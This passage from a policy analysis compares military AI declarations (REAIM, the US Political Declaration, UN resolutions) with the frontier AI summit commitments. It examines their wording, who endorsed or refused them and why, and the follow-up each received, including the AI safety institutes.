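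In New Delhi, companies also pledged to improve understanding of how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other matters, and to evaluate models in more languages and contexts, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Such evaluations could reveal safety failures that English tests miss. Unlike the Seoul pledges, these set no conditions under which a company should refuse to release a model.

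The change suited both the host and the United States. Singh's *From Safety to Impact* describes how the summit, the first of the series in a developing country, shifted decisively towards spreading AI, adopting it and using it for development. MeriTalk, a US technology news site, noted that the emphasis on voluntary measures and innovation matched the Trump administration's position. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, recalled in New Delhi that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

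Oddly, the military summit in A Coruña that same month was closer to the concerns of Bletchley, since its text at least mentioned superintelligence.

### Deactivating a weapon and withholding a model

Measure J of the Political Declaration and paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments both concern AI that turns out to be dangerous. They differ in what they require and in how easily outsiders could notice a breach.

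| | Measure J, November 2023 | Seoul paragraph IV, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise? | Endorsing states, for their armed forces | The companies that joined |
| What did they promise? | Appropriate safeguards against failure, for example a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves | Not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds |
| By when? | No date; it applies whenever they develop, deploy or use military AI | Framework due by the Paris summit in February 2025; no separate date for the promise itself |
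| Who could tell if they broke it? | Mainly the state's own defence staff | Mainly the company; in part its government, outside testers and the public |

An army might train an armed drone to find tanks. On a mission, the drone starts to follow a farmer's tractor, and the operator cannot call it back because the enemy is jamming the radio link. The army fitted a timer that grounds the drone after twenty minutes. If the army promised "appropriate" safeguards, whether it kept that promise depends on whether the timer counts as one. Steene and Jenks write that safeguards should be stronger when the possible consequences are graver, so a timer alone looks too weak for an armed drone near a village, but the state makes that judgement itself.

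Other governments would struggle to discover the fault, since measure F gives them no right to audit the drone. The endorsers promised to release "appropriate information" about implementation, but a general description of the army's safety policy would probably satisfy that promise. Outsiders might learn of the fault only if the drone hit the tractor and someone examined the wreckage.

A company might, for example, publish a threshold that rules out any model that can guide a beginner through making a deadly toxin. Its testers then find that a new model can do this, and when engineers add a filter, the testers get round it within a day. If the company has no better safeguard, it has promised not to release the model. This is a much clearer instruction than "appropriate safeguards", and the company cannot satisfy it with a weak filter.

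Outsiders could also check more of a company's promise than of an army's. They can read the threshold and, once the model is on sale, try to get past its filter themselves, whereas nobody outside an army can test its drones this way. The company still decides whether the remaining risk is below the threshold, and it might argue that a beginner could have found the same instructions in a library. The promise not to *develop* a model above the threshold is harder to check than the promise not to deploy it, because a company could keep training a dangerous model for months without the public knowing it exists.

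The two clauses also apply at different stages. Measure J covers deployed systems but sets no failure rate at which an army should ground its drones. Paragraph IV gives a reason to withhold a model before release, without expressly requiring a company to withdraw one that later proves dangerous. Withdrawal may not be possible for a model with openly published weights, since other people already have copies.

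Both promises could apply to the same system. The Seoul text makes no exception for military customers, so a company that sold a frontier model to an army would still have to respect the thresholds it had set. If the army's government had endorsed the Political Declaration, the army would also need safeguards for its use of the model.

### The two tracks on obligation, precision and delegation

None of the frontier texts creates a legal duty either.

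| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No legal duty; governments "resolve" to cooperate | Low | Almost none; a research network |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | No legal duty; support and shared intentions | Low | Almost none; a network of safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | No legal duty; plans | Low to moderate; two severe risks named | Little; a role in promoting external evaluations |
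| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | No legal duty; companies "will" act and "commit not to" deploy | Moderate on procedure, low on where to set limits | Little; outside evaluation where appropriate |
| Paris statement (2025) | No legal duty; priorities | Very low | Almost none; further cooperation |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | No legal duty; mostly takes note of initiatives | Very low | None |

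The firmest political wording is about equally strong in both tracks. States "will implement" the measures of the Political Declaration, and companies "will" set thresholds. But governments in the military track committed to restrain their own forces, while those in the frontier track mostly promised to cooperate and left the restraint to companies.

The Seoul commitments are more precise than the general military texts because companies must fill in the details and publish them. The commitments do not define how much help with a virus is too much, but a company's framework should. The Political Declaration does not require armies to publish anything comparable. The REAIM texts became more detailed between 2023 and 2026, while the frontier texts were most detailed in 2024 and then became vaguer.

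Delegation is weak in both tracks, but the frontier texts provide for some outside scrutiny. Companies agreed to consider independent evaluations "as appropriate", and ministers in Seoul accepted a growing role in promoting credible external tests of potentially dangerous models. Their safety institutes would also develop testing guidelines together.

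## Who endorsed the texts, who refused and why

Support for the REAIM texts fell from 61 states in 2024 to 45 in 2026, while about 90 countries and organisations endorsed the civilian declaration from New Delhi. But these totals are a poor guide to whether the most powerful countries endorsed a text. Only three of the nine main government texts have endorsements from both the United States and China, and those three commit endorsers to very little.

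### How many endorsed each text

| Text | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | 57 states |
| Political Declaration | 31 states besides the US on 1 November 2023; 54 states by March 2024 |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 states |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 states at the summit; 45 on a later list |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU |
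| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 states and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies; 20 by December 2025 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 62 states, the EU and the African Union |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | About 90 states and organisations |

Counts for the Political Declaration vary slightly, probably because some include the United States and others don't. The White House named 31 new endorsers on 1 November 2023, while Steene and Jenks give 32 for the same day. On 13 November the State Department announced that 45 foreign governments had joined the United States, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. Javadi and Onderco counted 51 states in January 2024, including every member of the EU, and Akin Gump gives 54 for the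 plenary meeting that March. So 14 governments joined in less than two weeks, but only about eight more in the following four months. Sixty countries attended the plenary, so at least six of them had not endorsed the declaration. It is unclear how many have joined since.

About 71% of the states at the governmental meeting in The Hague endorsed the REAIM Call to Action, compared with 64% of the states that attended in Seoul. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* puts the number of states at the Hague meeting at 80. For Seoul, the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) lists 61 endorsers, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives the attendance as 96.

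Only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit (41%) signed on the day, Reuters reported in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 signatories by 26 February, and a later list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45. Even if all ten later signatories had been at the summit, the share would be only 53%.

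The number of endorsers at the frontier AI summits depended heavily on whom the hosts invited. The Seoul Declaration has ten national endorsers because the leaders' session was limited to the G7, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Ministers from a wider group of countries met the next day. Bruun and colleagues count 62 states behind the Paris statement, and India counted about 90 countries and international organisations behind the New Delhi declaration. The summit texts gained endorsers as they became vaguer, but wider invitations would have raised the totals anyway.

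Of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Magic and NVIDIA from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not among the 20 companies.

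### Eight countries and nine texts

"Not invited" means that the organisers left the country out of the summit. A question mark means that the country's choice is unconfirmed.

| Text | US | China | UK | France | India | Russia | Israel | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not invited | No | Yes |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes |
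| Blueprint for Action (2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not invited | No | Yes |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement (2025) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not invited | ? | Yes |
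| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |

China almost certainly endorsed the 2023 Call to Action in The Hague, although press reports conflict. The 2026 Reuters story in Dawn describes the endorsers at both earlier summits as "excluding China". That is right for Seoul, and the story probably conflates the two summits. *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, by another Reuters reporter, Lee, reports that China endorsed the Call. Just Security, writing a month after the summit, counted every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia among the endorsers, and both RSIS and Javadi and Onderco also include China.

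Russia is missing from the endorsers partly because it was not invited to some of the summits. The Japan Times listed Russia among the participants that refused to back the Blueprint, but Fortune (2024) reported that the organisers had not invited it because of its invasion of Ukraine. Bruun and colleagues note that Russia was not on the guest list in Paris either. Its missing endorsements are therefore no evidence of what it thought of those texts, although its vote against the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI suggests that it would have refused anyway.

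Israel's position on the Political Declaration is less certain. It was not on the first list of 31 states, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*, but it could have joined later.

### China and the nuclear clause

In February 2023 China endorsed the Call to Action but not the American declaration launched on the same day. Javadi and Onderco describe the Political Declaration as a way for Washington to build a coalition around its own view of military AI, partly to influence China. They think the Call's drafters avoided mentioning the American text to keep China on board. Analysts quoted in Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* instead attributed China's choice to a preference for multilateral discussions over agreed limits on its military options. The Call suited that preference because it consisted largely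 of invitations to continue discussions.

China refused to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul, and many reports pointed to the sentence on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media (2024) linked the refusal to an earlier White House disclosure that China would not commit to such limits. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment, so the nuclear objection is an inference by outsiders rather than China's stated reason.

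The nuclear clause may not fully explain China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint. Two months after the Seoul summit, China's leader publicly agreed with the American president that humans should make decisions on nuclear use. China might still have disliked the Blueprint's broader wording, which covered "all actions" concerning the employment of nuclear weapons and could include software that helps detect an incoming missile. The leaders' agreement concerned only the decision itself. The clause may have been a sufficient reason to refuse in 2024, but China also stayed out of the revised Political Declaration and the Pathways, neither of which has a nuclear clause.

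The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada gives two other motives. The first is competition with the United States, whose export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. Beijing may therefore be wary of any framework that could slow its armed forces further. The second is a preference for rules made at the UN, where China had just sponsored a successful resolution on helping other countries build AI capacity. In Seoul, the Chinese delegation also pointed to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

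China's delegate in A Coruña, the arms control official Li Chijiang, took a similar position. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he called for weapons that "always remain under human control" and a larger UN role, and urged countries to stop pursuing absolute military advantage. Most of this is compatible with the Pathways, so the statement does not explain why China refused to sign.

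In an explanation summarised by Geopolitechs, *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang argued that "responsible use" was too vague, that the text did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had adopted AI early, and that China needed room to catch up. These are not official reasons, and they partly conflict, since a text too vague to restrain anyone would also leave China free to catch up. They are more consistent if China was worried about later rules. A government might reasonably fear that a vague principle will become a specific standard once its rivals have decided what "responsible" means.

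### The refusals in Paris and A Coruña

The United States and Britain refused to sign the main Paris statement, probably for different reasons. Bruun and colleagues report that observers saw the American refusal as a direct result of the new administration's opposition to regulation. Britain cited concerns about national security and "global governance". Its refusal surprised many people because Britain had started the summit series fifteen months earlier.

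Some commentators read Britain's decision not to sign as disapproval of the move away from safety, and also as a diplomatic manoeuvre in response to the new American position. The first reading is plausible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had called on governments not to sign because the statement lacked an ambitious commitment on safety. If Britain agreed, it found the statement too weak on security, while Washington objected to the summit's whole approach to governing AI. The list of signatories doesn't show why a country refused. Britain's explanation doesn't settle its motive either, because a government that mainly wanted to stay close to Washington would have said much the same.

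The American refusal in A Coruña is harder to attribute to the content of the text. The Pathways recommend testing, training and legal reviews, all of which appear in some form in the declaration the United States itself wrote. But the administration had since changed. In September 2025 the new administration told the UN Security Council that centralised control and global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. Three months later it voted against the UN resolution on military AI. It also sent a much smaller delegation to A Coruña than its predecessor had sent to Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

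Jin's explanation was that Washington wants to protect its lead in military AI and prefers to write rules with its allies, without China. The preference for working with allies fits the Biden administration's Political Declaration quite well, but it is less convincing as an explanation for 2026, when the United States stayed out even though most of the text's supporters were its allies.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave a more general reason for reluctance. He told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. But governments faced the same dilemma in 2023, when both China and the United States signed, so it cannot by itself explain why they later stopped.

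### Other states that declined

Israel attended the summit in The Hague but did not sign. Ynetnews (2023), an Israeli news site, attributed this to fear that the commitment would put the country at a disadvantage against its enemies. DailyAI suggested that both Israel and Ukraine stayed off the first list for the Political Declaration because they were using AI in wars. Ukraine later endorsed the Blueprint in 2024, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), and appears on the Spanish list for 2026, so using AI in a war evidently does not prevent a government from endorsing these texts.

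India attended the first two REAIM summits and endorsed neither outcome, yet it signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations. Its reasons for not endorsing the REAIM texts are less well documented than China's. Bruun and colleagues record that, in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, India had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", because it was unclear whether the requirement would apply at every stage from design to use. The same concern might well have made India hesitate over the REAIM texts, which cover the whole life of a system.

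Brazil, South Africa and Austria did not endorse the Call to Action. Just Security suggested that countries seeking a ban on autonomous weapons may have seen the emphasis on "responsible" AI as a risk to that goal. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty.

Some of the organisers' critics never had the chance to refuse. Iran complained that the organisers had excluded it from the first summit, according to Javadi and Onderco.

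### Why Washington and Beijing both endorsed the New Delhi declaration

In February 2026 the United States and China refused to endorse the Pathways in Spain, but about two weeks later both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, which required almost nothing of either. Its voluntary approach suited the United States, and its emphasis on spreading AI to developing countries suited China. Bruun and colleagues describe China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 as relying heavily on building capacity and on cooperation with states outside the Global North.

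The other two texts that both countries endorsed, the Call to Action and the Bletchley Declaration, were also vague. No text with a firm list of measures has been endorsed by both. But vague wording isn't enough to secure both endorsements, since the Paris statement was at least as vague as Bletchley's and the United States refused it. Political circumstances matter too. At the time of the Paris summit, the United States had a new administration that wanted to announce a change of direction, and a year later it could endorse a declaration that had moved towards its position.

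India's role as host may also have made a difference. Refusing its summit text would have hurt both countries diplomatically, since each wants influence in the developing world. There is no direct evidence that this affected either decision.

### Why support for REAIM fell in 2026

Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Both explanations could be partly true.

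The Pathways are more concrete than the earlier REAIM texts. An official who would have approved the Call to Action quickly might have needed to ask the defence ministry whether its record-keeping was good enough before endorsing the Pathways.

However, the endorsement of the other texts counts against this explanation. The Blueprint was more specific than the Call and had four more endorsers, even though China endorsed only the Call. The Political Declaration is about as detailed as the Pathways and more firmly worded, yet 54 states endorsed it. A government that had already promised to implement the Declaration's measures had little reason to fear the Pathways' recommendations.

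Greater detail may have attracted some support. Austria and Ireland were the only EU members that did not endorse the Call to Action in 2023, and both are on the Spanish list. Austria, which wants binding limits on autonomous weapons, may well have found more substance in the Pathways. But both countries had endorsed the Political Declaration by then, so they may simply have become more comfortable with such texts.

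People who study the process give more support to the explanation based on Washington. Horowitz and Kahn argue that states find it hard to sign statements of principle if they don't know how their relations with the United States will develop, or whether the great powers will oppose the text. RSIS adds that European governments were worried at the time about a possible American annexation of Greenland, on top of disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. It also thinks the summit lost momentum when Spain held it about five months late.

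But Spain's list of signatories includes many of the countries with the most to lose from a quarrel with Washington, among them Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Ukraine. Two months before the summit, governments had also shown that they were willing to disagree with Washington in public, when 167 states voted for the UN resolution on military AI and the United States was one of only five opponents.

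The UN vote is only partly comparable with the summit. Just 85 states came to A Coruña, so the Pathways could not have had 167 endorsers on the day. Even so, 94% of the states that voted or abstained supported the resolution, while 41% of those at the summit signed the Pathways. Supporting the resolution was also easier, because it arranged three days of informal talks and included no request that armies keep records. The large majority is therefore compatible with Afina's explanation. Diplomats in New York also vote on dozens of disarmament resolutions in a session, often following a long-standing national position, whereas endorsing a summit text requires a separate decision from the government.

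Five EU members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia) endorsed both the Call to Action and the Political Declaration but are not on the Spanish list. All five are on NATO's eastern side and depend heavily on American protection. This gives some support to the explanation about Washington, but they had just co-sponsored the UN resolution that the United States voted against. They might instead have wanted more freedom to use AI against a Russian attack, although Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did sign. It is unclear whether all five attended the summit.

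The ten late endorsements suggest that much of the hesitation was temporary. The Pathways was just as concrete when these governments endorsed it, so its wording alone cannot have been a lasting obstacle for them. Some may have needed longer to consult their defence ministries, which is more likely with a more detailed text. Others may have waited to see who else signed and whether Washington objected. The Pathways had 26 fewer endorsements than the Blueprint at the summit, and the late endorsements reduced that gap to 16.

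RSIS rejects a third explanation, that states now prefer to deal with military AI at the UN. It argues that the two efforts complement each other, since the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions. This explains well what the sponsors wanted, but other governments may have seen a UN process starting and decided that they no longer needed to sign anything in Spain.

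The change in Washington probably explains more of the fall than the wording does, though more through the loss of American lobbying than through fear. In autumn 2023, according to Javadi and Onderco, senior Biden administration officials worked hard to win support for the Political Declaration in a series of informal briefings. In 2026 nobody with comparable influence was asking undecided governments to sign. This would explain the late arrivals and the same governments' willingness to oppose Washington at the UN, where the resolution came to a vote whether or not anyone lobbied for it. The evidence is thin, though, and a published list of the first 35 signatories, with the dates the others joined, would help test this explanation.

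### Endorsers with no army or no frontier developer

The total of 45 states endorsing the Pathways gives equal weight to Iceland and Panama, which have no armies, and France, which has nuclear weapons. Iceland and Panama can fully support the recommendations on testing weapons and training soldiers without changing anything, but France would have to apply them to its military's weapons and software.

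An endorsement by a state without military AI still has some uses. A small country that buys surveillance drones could cite the Pathways when it asks the manufacturer for test records. A country that hosts foreign troops could ask what AI they use. Small states also have the same vote as large ones in the UN General Assembly, so their support would matter if governments tried to turn the principles into a treaty. In these cases the endorsement is evidence of what a government wants from others, but only weak evidence of how armies behave.

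An endorsement, even from a major military power, may reveal little if the text matches what the country already does, as the Political Declaration largely did for the United States and its NATO allies. A signature from a government with no military AI policies would be more informative if it then wrote some. RSIS argued in its commentary on the Blueprint that endorsements would not advance the governance of military AI unless states also committed resources.

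Endorsers of the Call to Action committed to even less. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) describes the listed countries as underlining the need to put responsible AI "higher on the political agenda", and by that standard a government fulfilled its commitment as soon as it signed.

The problem is worse for frontier AI because few countries have companies that can train the most capable models. Kenya and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither has a frontier developer to regulate, and neither can by itself make a company in California or Beijing delay a release. Their governments can still test foreign models, for example in Swahili or Kinyarwanda, where safeguards designed mainly for English may work badly. They can also join research networks and press the countries that have frontier developers to act.

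The companies that signed the pledges develop the models, so each signature covers a specific set of models. This makes the list of signatories more informative than the count of governments, and its gaps easier to identify. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so its models fall outside them, however many governments endorse a summit declaration. Some signatories do not train models near the frontier, so their promise to withhold a dangerous one may never require them to do anything.

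## What follow-up each set of commitments received

Follow-up here means anything that requires or helps the parties to return to a promise, such as a meeting, a staffed body, a report or a deadline. Organised follow-up to the Political Declaration began in 2024 but stopped after the US government changed in 2025. REAIM continued, and its sponsors brought part of its agenda to the UN. The frontier summits left more follow-up in place, mainly government institutes that test AI models. Governments set up no regular check on whether signatories had kept either their military or their frontier AI commitments.

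### The Political Declaration's plenary and working groups

In March 2024 the United States invited the endorsers of the Political Declaration to Maryland to discuss how to carry out its ten measures. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* reports that 46 endorsing governments attended, including the host, along with 14 observers that had not endorsed the text. The declaration had 54 endorsers by then, so eight missed this first meeting on implementation. Akin Gump counted 161 participants in total, so a typical delegation had two or three people.

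Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration should be "not just a piece of paper". The delegates set up three working groups, which together took on nine of the declaration's ten measures.

| Working group | Leads | Measures | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I and J | Well-defined uses, rigorous testing, safeguards against failure |
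| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F and G | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, training |
| Oversight | Austria | B, C and D | Legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, unintended bias |

No group was assigned Measure A, which says governments should ensure that their forces adopt the principles, presumably because each government has to do that itself. The groups had about a year to gather views from other governments before a second conference in 2025.

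The Pentagon also showed delegates an example of what the groups might produce, its online Responsible AI Toolkit. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, demonstrated the software and answered questions. He said afterwards that he wanted to move from high-level principles to tests and metrics that a government could use to show it was following them. The declaration needed this because measure I calls for testing but sets no standard. If the assurance group had agreed on even a common format for test results, armies could have compared their drone tests.

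The talks were private. Mallory Stewart, the State Department official who opened the conference, considered this an advantage because governments could discuss their difficulties with one another. That is plausible, since few armies would describe a failed test publicly. But the privacy also meant that outsiders could not know whether any endorser had changed its practice.

The process then stopped with the change of administration, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written just before the A Coruña summit. A later Just Security article, *AI in the Military Domain*, describes the US effort as suspended, so a future administration could presumably revive it. The second conference apparently never took place. All endorsers had promised to keep talking, so Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain could have tried to continue without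 the United States, but there is no sign that they did.

The Pentagon had also lost interest in the subject at home. Its January 2026 AI strategy permits "any lawful use" of the technology and, Just Security notes, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The administration therefore had little reason to organise meetings on how other armies could use AI responsibly.

### REAIM between the summits

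REAIM depended less on the US government. The Netherlands and South Korea founded it, and a different country has hosted each summit. Before the 2024 Seoul summit, the organisers held regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online session for Europe and North America. Governments that had played little part in the Call to Action could therefore comment on the Blueprint before it was finished. The consultations helped prepare the Blueprint, but they did not review what endorsers had done about the Call to Action.

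The summit in The Hague also led to the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), an independent group of experts led by Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister. The Dutch government gave it a two-year mandate to turn the summits' principles into guidance. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, covers the technology and its military uses first, then makes recommendations for states, armed forces and companies, according to its contents page.

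South Korea launched the report in September 2025 at a debate it had called in the UN Security Council. Bruun and colleagues point out that this kept REAIM active after Spain had postponed the third summit. But the commission could only advise and had no authority to ask a defence ministry for its test records. The permanent dialogue and expert network it proposed could have continued its work, but the endorsers of the Pathways adopted neither.

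The A Coruña programme had three themes: the technology, its applications in armed forces, and governance. None was specifically a review of what endorsers had done since Seoul. Each REAIM summit has produced a new document, which a government can endorse without reporting what it did about the last. Governments can also stop endorsing them without explanation, as many did in 2026.

For four months it was unclear whether there would be a fourth summit, and some observers expected A Coruña to be the last. In June 2026 Kenya, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit and held the African consultation, announced that it would host the next one in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security suggests that the organisers could use the Nairobi summit to give developing countries better access to the companies that build military AI. The article also notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the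 way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI, so American officials might still attend.

### How military AI reached the UN General Assembly

Immediately after the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly. All member states can vote on disarmament resolutions, first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly, and neither vote requires consensus. The sponsors have proposed a new text every autumn since.

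| Year | Main step | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Secretary-General collects states' views and writes a report | 165 in the First Committee |
| 2025 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva | 167 in the full Assembly |
| 2026 | A "structured dialogue" | 171 in the First Committee |

In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in the committee, and six states abstained, according to a UN press release. The Dutch think tank HCSS gives different figures, 159 in favour, two against and five abstentions, probably from the final vote in the full Assembly that December. The United States voted for the text, which became resolution 79/239.

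The resolution led to a report by Secretary-General António Guterres in June 2025. It draws on 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, though 165 states had voted for the resolution in committee. The rest came from bodies such as the Red Cross, campaign groups and companies. A similar request on autonomous weapons in 2024 had brought submissions from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues infer that states are better able to address autonomous weapons, or at least have more developed positions on them. That seems right, since diplomats had been discussing those weapons for a decade.

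States named eleven priorities for further talks, including compliance with international law, common definitions, software that directly supports combat, and national regulation of private companies. Guterres urged states to take concrete steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He also asked all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

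The report describes both the Political Declaration and REAIM as existing initiatives. Some states found them useful but worried that efforts outside the UN would fragment the work and undermine more inclusive talks. Guterres was summarising opinions, so he did not assess how well the endorsers had kept either set of promises.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58, sponsored by the Netherlands, South Korea and 66 other states, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. In committee, the American delegation had repeated its objection to centralised control over AI and said that a UN role in deciding the technology's future would violate national sovereignty. This was a strong reaction to three days of informal talks, but it makes more sense if the United States was thinking of what might follow.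 The sponsors had already moved from a report to a meeting and were likely to ask for more.

In the same session, Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to another UN press release. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, even though all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. Mexico's text covered more than those decisions. It demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, which could include software that only passes on a warning. The resolution created no new process.

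### The Geneva exchanges and the vote of October 2026

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, as the first UN gathering devoted to military AI as a whole. Experts described applications now in use, including the Maven Smart System, which the US military had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. The United States, which has perhaps the most experience with such software, did not attend.

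Participants considered measures including a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. They reached no consensus on any of them, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. They largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, proposed that governments spend the following months considering what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

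The Assembly had authorised the meeting only for an exchange of views, so it could hardly have produced more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* explains that the UN's disarmament office was to write a summary for the autumn session.

Just Security reports that most governments wanted the next step to be a new UN process open to every state. Many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious form. All UN members can join such a group, and the General Assembly sets its subjects. Several states wanted the group to focus on a few practical topics, such as confidence-building measures (steps like sharing information to reduce suspicion between armies) and how to design responsible systems.

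China supported a new UN process. Russia called REAIM "destructive" but said it could accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers. Russia suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, where all members deliberate and any one can block a recommendation, but American objections to an agenda item on new technologies had just prevented that commission from meeting formally in 2026.

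If the sponsors accept Russia's condition that the group decide by consensus, Russia and perhaps the United States are more likely to take part, but either could then block every result. Under majority voting, the group could adopt recommendations that the most heavily armed states ignore. Just Security argues that the sponsors should go ahead even without the United States, which could join later. This is probably the better choice for voluntary guidance, because other armies could start using it in the meantime.

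On 17 June, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) also opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva, which combines research, training and discussion. UNIDIR (2026) scheduled an event on the centre's first six months. The centre's researchers can preserve expertise between meetings, which the Global Commission could not do with a fixed mandate, but they cannot negotiate for governments or inspect armies.

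On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted the third Dutch and Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to South Korea's official news site (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The name suggests something more organised than the informal exchanges in June, but it may not be a working group that has to deliver recommendations.

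The timing may explain the modest choice. The committee voted just over two weeks before the CCW conference on autonomous weapons, and many governments had wanted to know the outcome of that conference before committing to another process. In November the conference chair announced that the 128 participating states would spend two years drafting an instrument on those weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Diplomats will therefore have to follow both sets of talks, which could be a serious problem for a small country with one or two disarmament staff in Geneva.

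### The AI safety institutes

For the frontier AI commitments, governments put more of their effort into permanent staff. Britain turned a government task force with £100 million in initial funding into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States announced its own institute at the same time and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up institutes in 2024.

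The institutes gave governments some ability to examine models for themselves. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after their release. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Among other things, they assessed how much each model could help with dangerous biology or cyberattacks.

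Such a test provides useful evidence about a company's promise, but it is not a review of that promise. If an institute finds that a new model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, the company's own framework determines whether the result crosses a threshold, and the company decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. The institute can advise a delay but cannot order one. It also needs the company's consent to access the model, so if the company refuses, there may be no test.

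Both governments changed their institutes in 2025.

| Body | Original name | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from June 2025 |
| Network of institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, from December 2025 |

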